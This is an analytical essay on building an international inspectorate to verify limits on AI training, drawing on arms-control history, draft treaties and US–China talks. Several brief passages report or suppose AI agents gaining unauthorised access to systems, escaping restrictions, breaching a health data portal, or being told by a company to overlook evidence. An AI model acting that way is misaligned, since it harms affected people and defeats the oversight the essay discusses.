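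The OPCW itself took much longer to start. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission then spent more than four years in The Hague writing procedures and training inspectors. The commission could not have sent inspectors out earlier, even if they had been ready, because the Convention could not take effect until 180 days after the sixty-fifth country ratified it. The delay therefore does not show that an inspectorate takes four years to build.

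The American agency also spent some of its 206 days waiting for the Senate and the Supreme Soviet, and it had finished rehearsing three weeks before it was allowed to start inspections. The intervals show how soon inspectors began work, but they only roughly measure how long preparation took, because they include diplomatic delays.

### Staff and methods on loan

All three fast starters relied on people and methods that already existed.

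American officials argued over whether to create a new agency or enlarge an old one. Planners expected to need 200 inspectors, 200 escorts for visiting Soviet teams and 200 aircrew, as well as managers and trainers. Some officials wanted the Defense Nuclear Agency to take on the work, because a new organisation would struggle to find and transfer so many people. The task force feared that a unit inside a larger agency would lose out when competing for money and staff. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs chose a separate agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Defense Nuclear Agency provided its logistics and the Defense Intelligence College organised its training.

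The agency's staff were also experienced. Some of the officers had commanded or served in units that operated the missiles the treaty banned. Others had helped negotiate the treaty in Geneva or worked as military attachés in Moscow, and many of the non-commissioned officers were trained Russian linguists, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Defense Nuclear Agency had also paid for earlier research on on-site inspection, including Baker, Hart and Doherty's *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, apparently under a 1983 contract. The Soviet Union also created a new body, which was part of the Defence Ministry and led by a general from the missile forces, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

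UNSCOM had less to copy, because there were no international inspections yet for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by the UN commission that later replaced UNSCOM, lists four sources of methods:

- UN investigations of chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq war
- the IAEA's nuclear inspections
- site visits under other arms agreements
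- practice inspections that some governments had held to prepare for a chemical weapons treaty

Most of the inspectors came from leading national laboratories or were advisers to national delegations at the disarmament talks in Geneva, where countries were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Years of preparation for that treaty therefore helped staff an inspectorate that nobody had planned.

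Governments kept helping UNSCOM for years. It spent about $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments lent or donated aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much, according to the UN.

The Syrian mission is the weakest evidence for waiting to build an inspection body. It started in nine days because it was a joint operation by two existing organisations, so its speed is an argument for already having a body like the OPCW. The OPCW was sixteen years old and had inspectors, chemical safety training and detailed procedures. The UN brought security officers, interpreters, a doctor and experience of working in war zones. The two organisations had signed a cooperation agreement in 2001 and another on security in 2011. The legal authority was also in place, since Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to apply it at once.

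Iraq offers a more direct comparison between old and new bodies, because the same resolution gave nuclear inspections to the IAEA, founded in 1957, and the rest to the newly created UNSCOM. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in mid-May, about three and a half weeks before UNSCOM's. UNSCOM helped the IAEA, and chemical sites full of unexploded bombs were probably harder to prepare for, so the gap does not reflect experience alone. Even so, with enough borrowed staff, the new body was only slightly slower than the established one.

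The American agency later became a predecessor itself, as the United States used it to prepare for new treaties before their texts were final. In June 1990, a presidential directive let the agency plan and train for two treaties still under negotiation. One covered conventional forces in Europe and was signed that November. The other, START, covered long-range nuclear weapons and was signed in July 1991. The agency had grown to 760 people by 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

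### After the first visit

The date of the first inspection is a poor guide to when inspectors could reliably detect cheating. In April 1991, Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's inspectors came to suspect otherwise, but Iraq did not admit the programme's full scope until August 1995, after the head of its military industries defected to Jordan. Iraq had also secretly destroyed large numbers of weapons, and admitted in March 1992 that it had not declared more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles.

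Some of UNSCOM's difficulties came from how it was staffed, although better preparation could not have made Iraq honest. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), training usually lasted between a few days and a week. Most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, and until 1993 headquarters staff on loan often left within a year. By 1993, UNSCOM had realised it needed people who knew Iraq's programmes well and stayed longer.

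Governments also paid the salaries of the staff they lent, and the *Compendium* says it was sometimes hard to prove that these staff answered only to the Commission. Some samples went to a single national laboratory, and Iraq disputed several of the results. Iraq also accused the Commission of serving other purposes, and relations broke down in 1998.

The Commission's funding was also unreliable. Iraq was supposed to pay for the inspections but for years refused to sell oil under UN control. In October 1996, the chairman warned that the Commission would have to start shutting down in January unless it received new funds.

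When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, the new body corrected many of these problems. It hired most of its inspectors as UN staff, trained everyone before they went to Iraq, bought its own equipment and kept a list of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries. Those changes took time that UNSCOM did not have in 1991, but a predecessor to an AI verification body could make them before an emergency.

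SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* reports that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had accomplished their task by 1997. But the work had taken about six years, and nobody could confirm that they had succeeded until after another war. UNSCOM also had unusual powers. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls the system unique because the Security Council imposed it after a military defeat. Governments that sign an AI treaty voluntarily would be unlikely to accept the same terms.

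The American agency had an easier task, but it too kept building after the first visit. It stationed inspectors at the gate of the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted missile slightly larger than the banned one. The inspectors had to make sure that no banned missile was hidden inside a permitted one. They began work in July 1988, but the two governments did not finish writing the detailed inspection procedures until December 1989. The inspectors' X-ray imaging system did not start operating until March 1990, nearly 21 months after they began. An AI inspectorate could easily have its people ready well before its chip counts and workload sensors.

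### What an AI inspectorate could borrow

Engineers who have run large AI training jobs are the closest equivalent to missile officers, because they would recognise a suspicious log as the officers recognised a missile. The Pentagon could transfer an officer within weeks, but most of these engineers work for the companies that inspectors would visit.

Other parts of the job would be easier to staff. Customs officers and auditors already check serial numbers and sales records, and data centre technicians know how to find a particular chip. Former IAEA inspectors could train them, and the AI safety institutes could supply evaluators to verify compliance with a capability ban.

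Far fewer methods have been tested for workload verification, which inspectors would need to determine what the chips had done. UNSCOM could draw on practice inspections of real chemical sites, while an AI body would have results such as the power measurements on a single NVIDIA chip. Aaron Scher and Thiergart estimate that several methods could take years to develop. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the subject "early stage research" and said that researchers were not sure which approach would work.

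Britain assembled a team and began testing AI models within about ten months. It announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute had begun testing models by February 2024, and in May it published its first results, for five models that it did not name.

It too relied on outside expertise. Early senior staff came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford University, and the taskforce worked with ARC Evals, now called METR. The institute advertised some technical posts at up to about £145,000 (roughly $180,000) a year. That is well above the salaries Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for nuclear and chemical inspectors, but far below those of senior engineers at AI companies. A government can therefore hire capable people without matching the industry's highest salaries, at least when it has only a few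 dozen posts to fill and the work is new.

Britain's institute took ten months, which is fast for a government that started with almost no specialists of its own. But it was slower than any of the three inspectorates in the table that started quickly, even though Britain did not have to negotiate with another state or enter a site against anyone's wishes. Companies volunteered their models for testing. An inspectorate would need people who could work without that cooperation, and many more of them.

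### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes "whole-lab inspection". This would avoid the need for most of the missing technology by giving inspectors much greater access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of how the chips were used, but could not change anything or operate the systems. The commentary compares what they could see to what a company's head of information security can see.

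The proposal relies on records that companies already keep. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and all of them save logs of experiments to track computing costs. Inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check what they were for. They would also question employees and examine equipment. If they doubted a log entry, they could ask the engineer who ran the job to explain it.

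This access would let inspectors check rules that sensors cannot. Governments could forbid AI systems from designing their successors without human involvement, or limit how long an AI agent may work alone. They could restrict post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training, to approved subjects such as medicine or resistance to attack. Inspectors would look at the training data and measure how much more capable the model had become.

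AI Frontiers concludes that a slowdown needs no new invention, only political will. Inspectors could sustain the slowdown for years while researchers developed less intrusive methods. Scher and Thiergart also thought that inspectors' access could make up for missing instruments, but whole-lab inspection goes further because it would open the companies' research, as well as their data centres, to inspectors.

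The obvious objection to inspections is that inspectors who read a company's code would learn its most valuable methods while working for a rival government. The commentary argues that inspections would reveal little that a determined government could not obtain anyway, because the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and publish research, spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into networks or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

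That reply is partly right, but a spy may steal one method and miss the next, while an inspector with a permanent company login would see both. If that reply were entirely right, each government could already see clearly into the other's companies and would have little need for inspectors. Companies and security agencies are also spending money to stop the leaks, and officials might struggle to explain why they were openly giving the other side access.

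The second objection is that inspectors inside known companies would not see a state's secret laboratory. AI Frontiers proposes that the main chip makers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the total with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any that are missing.

This is the right method, but it would have to be very accurate. If the records covered five million chips and inspectors could account for 98 per cent of them, the 100,000 missing chips would be enough to reach the cap of 10^27 operations in about 290 days. Some of those chips would have broken or gone to small businesses, and inspectors would need time to find out which.

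The commentary does not estimate how many inspectors the plan would need, but it suggests that AI agents could read the huge volume of company data and flag anything suspicious for people to review. These could be the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trusted. Outside agents would be much safer, since a company that wanted to cheat could easily instruct its own agents to overlook the evidence. But outside agents would also have to read the company's secrets, and the host government would want to know where those secrets were stored.

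As a rough guide, the INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at a single factory gate. If each government posted 30 people at each of five companies and twenty data centres in the other country, it would need 750 inspectors, about as many people as the whole American inspection agency had in 1994. That agency took several years to reach that size, and it served several treaties. Some AI sites would need fewer than 30 people, but many inspectors would need to understand training code, and the Americans posted to China would need to read Chinese.

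The logs may also be wrong if AI agents have gained access that the company did not authorise, as in the Hugging Face incident. Interviews and physical checks would help, although employees might not know what the agents had done.

An AI Frontiers commentary notes that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and the American inspectors had begun training before the treaty was signed. At Votkinsk, American inspectors watched the gate and patrolled the perimeter, whereas inspectors covering a whole AI lab would work inside it and read the designs. Accepting such intrusive inspections might take more political will than accepting the INF Treaty did, and according to the commentary, governments will probably find that will only after a serious shock.

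Even so, whole-lab inspection offers the strongest case for waiting to build an inspection body. Inspectors could start with existing methods, and a determined government could probably recruit a first team within months. Early preparation would also be easier, because a willing company could give a small group of outsiders read-only access and let them try to find a hidden training run. That would show how many people the work needs and which records they can trust.

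### A treaty that creates its own agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI far beyond human abilities, and has drafted a treaty to enforce it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's staff stress that they are not policymakers and that the draft's numbers are guesses.

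The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the cap in the two-state example. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to report it first and submit its code. Countries would also have to move almost all AI chips into declared and monitored sites. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

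A new International Superintelligence Agency would check compliance. Its member states would meet at least once a year, and a 15-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would approve challenge inspections by majority vote. The technical staff would start with separate divisions for tracking chips and for checking how people used them. If a delay would be dangerous, the agency's head could immediately tighten the computing limits for 30 days. Keeping them tighter after that would require the council's agreement. This power would help the rules keep up with AI, which changes faster than treaties do.

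The agency in MIRI's draft treaty would have a very demanding first few months. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find its chip clusters, list them and move them to declared sites, while the agency monitored the process and inspected sites in person. UNSCOM sent out its first chemical inspectors in 67 days, but it had only one country to inspect. The American agency conducted 133 inspections in 60 days, but its treaty had already listed the sites. MIRI's agency would have to check unlisted clusters around the world, many of them small. A hundred chips of the kind in the two-state example could exceed the draft's training limit in about 290 days, so the agency could not safely concentrate on giant data centres.

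Staff shortages could also weaken the rules on smaller training runs. If the agency did not answer a developer's report within 30 days, the run would count as approved under the draft. The agency could extend the deadline, but if it was new and had a backlog, it might have to do so for almost every developer. Governments could appeal against long delays and might press the agency to approve runs that nobody had examined properly.

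Scher described an earlier version of the treaty in his 2025 talk. He thought inspectors could find large data centres and track new chips, because he believed about three factories made the key component for nearly all of them. He was less sure about small data centres, and called the ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points. A new agency would therefore have to develop some of its methods while already responsible for enforcing the treaty.

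Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty could give some of its tasks to an existing organisation. The IAEA's original job was broader than serving such a treaty, and it already had inspectors when the treaty took effect in 1970. According to MIRI's note to *Article III*, "no such international body exists yet" for AI, and the proposed AI treaty must commit its members to creating one.

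## Would the United States and China accept any of these bodies?

Nobody could impose inspections on the United States or China as the Security Council did on Iraq, so inspectors could enter data centres in either country only if that country's government agreed. According to the UN Panel's figures, if the United States refused, a verification body could inspect at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If only China refused, the body could in principle inspect 85 per cent, but the American government would be very unlikely to let inspectors into its companies while those of its main rival stayed closed. Either country's refusal would therefore probably end the scheme.

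A predecessor can start work, such as testing power sensors in Singapore, without approval from the United States or China. But both governments would later have to accept its methods or its staff, and their recent policies suggest that this would be hard.

### American policy

Donald Trump has rejected international control in broad terms. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence". He took the same position at the UN in September, and American diplomats had objected in February to the appointment of the UN Panel's members. Taken literally, his words rule out any kind of inspectorate. He has also said that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", which leaves open who would monitor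 it.

The United States takes part in international work on AI when the work creates no binding rules and American officials have a lot of influence over it. NIST says that its centre, CAISI, founded the Network and that the members' February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. This influence gives the United States a reason to stay.

The US administration prefers voluntary commitments at home. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have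 minimum standards for their controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The accord does not provide verification between states, because each company hires its own auditor and no foreign government has a right to the results. But a later inspectorate could use what the auditors would learn about which records a frontier developer keeps, how much an outsider can read without endangering trade secrets, and how often the records are wrong. The companies have also promised controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and inspectors would need similar controls before they could trust a job log.

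### China's new organisation

According to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026), China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not part of the UN, since the agreement describes it as an independent organisation of governments.

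On paper, the organisation has members and a headquarters in Shanghai, but it is unclear whether it has begun work. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a budget, a director or the date the agreement takes effect. The stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They don't include inspections or limits on training.

In Shanghai the next day, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and called for AI to remain under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was probably referring to American limits on chip exports, which Washington justifies on security grounds. For Beijing, rules on AI safety are therefore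 hard to separate from rules on who may buy chips.

WAICO could be considered a fifth candidate, but China leads it and the United States is absent, which is the reverse of the Network's main weakness. Of the members that Xinhua names, only China trains models close to the frontier, so the other members' inspectors would have little to practise on. WAICO's courses could help poorer countries prepare declarations under a worldwide treaty. But if the Network and WAICO each wrote inspection methods, a treaty body could inherit two incompatible sets, each backed by a great power.

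### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023. The early talks went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, the Chinese side treated the subject as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

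Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, alarmed both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first formal AI dialogue in the United States that September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

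Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to InfoCom, the White House did not specify in its announcement when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

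Several exchanges followed, but it is unclear whether the formal second round took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed a second round for the 27th. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December.

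Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general, with Xi telling Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

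According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because an inspector would have to examine the software that armed forces use to command operations, and a government could change it after the inspector left. A cap on training runs is much easier to check, because a large run occupies a data centre for months.

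There is no public sign that the United States and China have discussed inspections. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes three subjects planned for the November talks: a common scale for grading AI risks, a procedure for reporting incidents, and a larger say for China and other countries in discussions of AI.

The reporting procedure comes closest to verification. 玉渊谭天 thinks it should specify which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to do so. To enforce the consequences for not reporting, each government would need a way to discover incidents that the other had not reported. China might find out for itself if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, but if the agent escaped its restrictions without leaving the developer's network,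 China would have to rely on what the US government chose to disclose.

The channel could also create some of the working relationships that a predecessor should provide. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff, who might come from existing safety institutes or new regulators. After a year or two, a small group of engineers on each side would know whom to call and how much to trust the answer. They would have practised comparing evidence about real events, though they would not have inspected anything.

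### Chips, declarations and mistrust

The dispute over chips continued throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry, which had announced the AI dialogue, called these rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

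This dispute would immediately affect the chip register, which is otherwise one of the easiest methods to introduce. American officials could compare the serial numbers on China's list with sales records, identify any smuggled chips and punish the sellers. Chinese officials would foresee this and might leave those chips off the list. China would then be in breach of the treaty from the first day, for reasons unrelated to any secret training run.

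Negotiators could deal with this by agreeing not to punish anyone for chips already in place. Alternatively, a neutral secretariat could hold and check the serial numbers, and tell the United States only whether the totals were right. This is a good reason to involve an international body even in a treaty between two states. The IAEA's practice of keeping states' declarations confidential would be a useful model.

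American officials worry instead about losing their lead. Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep it, and that China is probably many years behind in making chips. A cap on training runs would usually constrain the leader first, so opponents in Washington would say it gave China time to catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But he also calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

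His forecast is plausible, given that the two governments have yet to define an incident. But it is based on current politics, and American policy on talks with China changed within weeks after Mythos appeared.

### Could the two countries inspect each other?

If the United States and China agreed on limits, they might not need any of the four candidates, because they could inspect each other, as parties to bilateral treaties usually have. The United States could start with CAISI's evaluators and the officials who enforce chip controls, and China could start with the organisations that do work like CAISI's.

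Mutual inspection also avoids Washington's main stated objection to international bodies, because each government would judge for itself whether the other was complying. But American companies would have to admit inspectors who worked for the Chinese government, and might find international civil servants easier to accept.

Each country could train its inspectors on its own, but engineers from both would have to vet the instruments together. They could begin vetting before there is a treaty.

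The dialogue already offers a modest way to start. Bessent expected it to include exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also describes plans to share testing methods. The two sides could begin with a joint test of a downloadable model, like the Network's first joint test. They could then try a hardware exercise. One team would hide a small training job on a university's chips, and the other would try to find it from the power readings.

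For verification methods, such joint work could replace an international predecessor. It might even work better, because the engineers who approved a sensor would be advising the two governments that had to rely on it.

But a bilateral programme would be easy to stop. The AI dialogue is attached to trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The seismic experts were better protected because their mandate came from a standing conference with many members. American export rules might also limit which chips the engineers could use together and what they could tell each other.

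Some of the work could take place below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and developing procedures for others to adopt. The idea has some appeal because many of the leading American developers are in California. The state could host a joint trial at a university, but the US Constitution bars it from making treaties, so it could not give Chinese inspectors a treaty right to enter a company.

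### Countries outside the deal

A bilateral agreement would leave other countries exposed to risks they could not check. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia has no part in the channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up, so if a similar agent caused more damage, the Australian government would depend on the American government or the company for an explanation.

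The main objection to relying on only two inspectorates is that other countries could not verify their findings. The governments that signed the Call would have little use for a private agreement whose findings they never saw. Even if the United States and China published those findings, outsiders would have no way to tell whether the two had quietly agreed to overlook something. Accascina makes a similar complaint about British and American model tests.

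Including other countries would also have a practical benefit, because inspectors who worked only in the United States and China could miss a violation elsewhere. A Chinese or American developer that rented 50,000 chips in each of two other countries and linked them could reach the cap in about 290 days while every data centre at home passed inspection. KJZZ reported that Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, more of the world's computing power would be where bilateral inspectors could see it, though companies from other countries could still build anywhere.

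TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands also hold sales records that both sides would need. The Dutch government could reasonably ask to see some results in return for its help. Taiwan is harder to include because Beijing claims it as part of China and would oppose its membership in an international body. The inspectors might have to get TSMC's records directly from the company.

As a compromise, the two powers could inspect each other first and send their reports to a small secretariat, with other states joining later. Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as more states join, so an international predecessor would be much more useful if the agreement grew than at the start.

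### Where the two powers stand

None of the four candidates has the clear backing of both governments for AI verification. The IAEA comes closest on membership, but neither government is known to have proposed that it take on this role.

| Candidate | United States: member? | United States: position | China: member? | China: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Yes, a founder | Supports it as a forum for testing methods and for advancing American interests | No | No known public position |
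| IAEA | Yes | No known position on an AI role | Yes | No known position on an AI role |
| OECD | Yes | Backed its monitoring of the voluntary Hiroshima code, as a G7 member in 2024; no known position on inspections | No; a "key partner" without a vote | No known position on an AI verification role |
| UN Panel | States are not members; two Americans serve in a personal capacity | Objected to the appointment of its members and rejects international authority over AI | States are not members; two Chinese nationals serve in a personal capacity | Does not object to AI oversight within the UN; no known position on giving the Panel verification work |

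## How much time would a predecessor save, and at what cost?

Even without US and Chinese backing, a predecessor could be worth paying for if it brought inspections forward by enough. The relevant delay is the time between governments deciding to limit AI and the first credible inspection. It depends on how long it takes to develop methods, find and train staff, and set up the legal right to inspect.

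### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that methods take 24 months, staffing 15 and legal set-up 6, and that separate teams start all three jobs on the day of the decision. Inspections can begin when the slowest team has finished:

*delay = the longest of methods, staffing and legal set-up*

With no preparation, the delay is 24 months. If a predecessor has already done 18 months of research, the methods need only 6 more months, and the delay falls to the 15 months needed for staffing. If the predecessor has also done 12 months of staffing work, the delay falls to 6 months. The staffing work alone saves no time, because the inspectors would be ready after 3 months and would then wait another 21 for their methods.

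People who favor building the body later assume different numbers. If simple methods take 3 months and borrowing inspectors takes another 3, legal set-up is the slowest job, and the delay is 6 months with or without a predecessor.

| Preparation before the decision | Methods, staffing, legal set-up (months left) | Delay if the jobs run in parallel | Delay if they run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
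| None | 24, 15, 6 | 24 | 45 |
| 12 months of staffing work | 24, 3, 6 | 24 | 33 |
| 18 months of research | 6, 15, 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Both | 6, 3, 6 | 6 | 15 |
| None, with simple methods and borrowed inspectors | 3, 3, 6 | 6 | 12 |

The last column shows what happens if each job has to wait for the one before. Every month of preparation then saves a month, so staffing work is useful by itself. A predecessor could save up to 6 months, even with simple methods and borrowed inspectors.

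In practice, research and staffing would partly overlap. Recruiters can hire people while researchers are still working, but inspectors can't train on a sensor until it exists. If the last 3 of the 15 staffing months are training on finished methods, the delay is 27 months with no preparation and 9 months with both research and staffing preparation. Staffing preparation alone would still save no time.

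### Which numbers are realistic?

The two camps could agree on all this arithmetic and still disagree about a predecessor, because they expect inspectors to use different methods. Scher and Thiergart's estimates for tamper-proof monitoring hardware run from one to five years. The online analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers cruder measures, and its author thinks that, with a year's notice, a government could securely remove the fast connections between chips or limit how much data they carry. Whole-lab inspection, which AI Frontiers proposed, needs no new devices. Estimates of 24 months and 3 months can therefore both be right, but the 3-month approach requires states to show inspectors far more.

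Borrowed inspectors are a reasonable assumption for a treaty between two states, because the states would probably send their own officials anyway. But past inspectors did not have to read training code, so 3 months may be optimistic for AI.

Six months for the legal work is probably optimistic too. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Sealed* that a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, the highest bar in any democracy. If ratification took 30 months, every delay in the parallel column would become 30 months, and the predecessor would save no time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to take effect, so a wait this long is possible.

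Governments could avoid ratification by making a political agreement, as they did with Iran in 2015. Developing methods or hiring staff would then be the slowest step again, so a predecessor would be most useful for a quick, informal deal. But a later US president can easily leave such a deal, as Donald Trump did.

The example also assumes that a month of research before the decision replaces a month of research after it. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* gives a good reason to doubt this. According to the essay, fewer than 100 full-time specialists now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and a crisis could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. If work divided perfectly, 10,000 people would need less than a week to match what 100 people do in 18 months.

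Several steps of the methods job have to run in sequence, however many people governments hire, because a factory needs time to make a device and attackers cannot test a device before it exists. Even so, early research may save less time than it takes. If each month of it saved only 10 days, 18 months of research would cut the methods job from 24 months to about 18, and the predecessor would save 6 months instead of 9.

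Some early work would be hard to make up for later, even with a lot of money. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start tracking the resale of AI chips well before any agreement. An inspectorate founded in 2030 could hire thousands of investigators and still struggle to work out who bought a used chip in 2027.

### The calendar of AI progress

How much these savings matter depends on how soon governments will need the inspectors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites two forecasts of when AI systems will do the research that improves AI. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of this research by 2028, while METR estimates with a simple model that AI will do more than 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. These forecasts are not quite equivalent, because the last 1 per cent of tasks could hold up the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent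 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) cites independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

A predecessor that started work in January 2027 would finish its 18 months of research in July 2028. If governments made their decision then, inspections could start in January 2029 at the earliest, which would be too late on the fast forecast. An unprepared body could start inspections on the same date if governments decided in January 2027. If the fast forecast is right, simple methods and an early decision are therefore better than incubation.

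Under METR's forecast, there would be time to incubate an inspectorate and test it thoroughly. But if governments used none of that time to prepare and decided in January 2031, the 24-month delay would last until January 2033.

Automated research might also change less than these dates suggest. IFP notes that it might only keep AI improving at its current pace, and that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found no recent acceleration in its tests as of August 2026.

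Rivalry between the United States and China leaves less time to set up inspections than either forecast does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *The scramble* gives a guess of 10 to 14 months. On both estimates, if a president stopped American training runs on the day of the decision and then waited 24 months for inspectors, the country would lose its lead long before they arrived. Few presidents would accept that, so American companies would probably keep training until inspections began. A 6-month delay would be much easier to accept, whether preparation or simple methods made it possible.

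### What incubation could cost

A predecessor could develop the wrong methods. If it spent 18 months on methods for verifying a compute cap and governments then banned certain capabilities instead, developing the right methods could still take 24 months. It could take even longer if officials insisted on using what they had already paid for.

Methods designed for the right limit can also become outdated. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^27 operations by using about 4 × 10^25. If governments lowered the limit to keep up, inspectors would have to cover much smaller data centres than their procedures were designed for.

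Much of the work may be the same whatever the rule. Baker and colleagues think inspectors will usually have to identify which models, data and code ran on the chips before they can apply any test. But Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that some tools can check several rules and others only one. Amodo, which builds such tools, wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most. A predecessor could reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong rule by working mainly on tools with several uses and leaving final standards to the negotiators.

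The founding members could also shape the body in ways that later members reject. They would choose the equipment suppliers, the working language, the senior staff and the acceptable error rates. If China then joined and spent nine months checking every device, the methods job in the example would take 15 months instead of 6, and the total time saved would fall from 18 months to 9.

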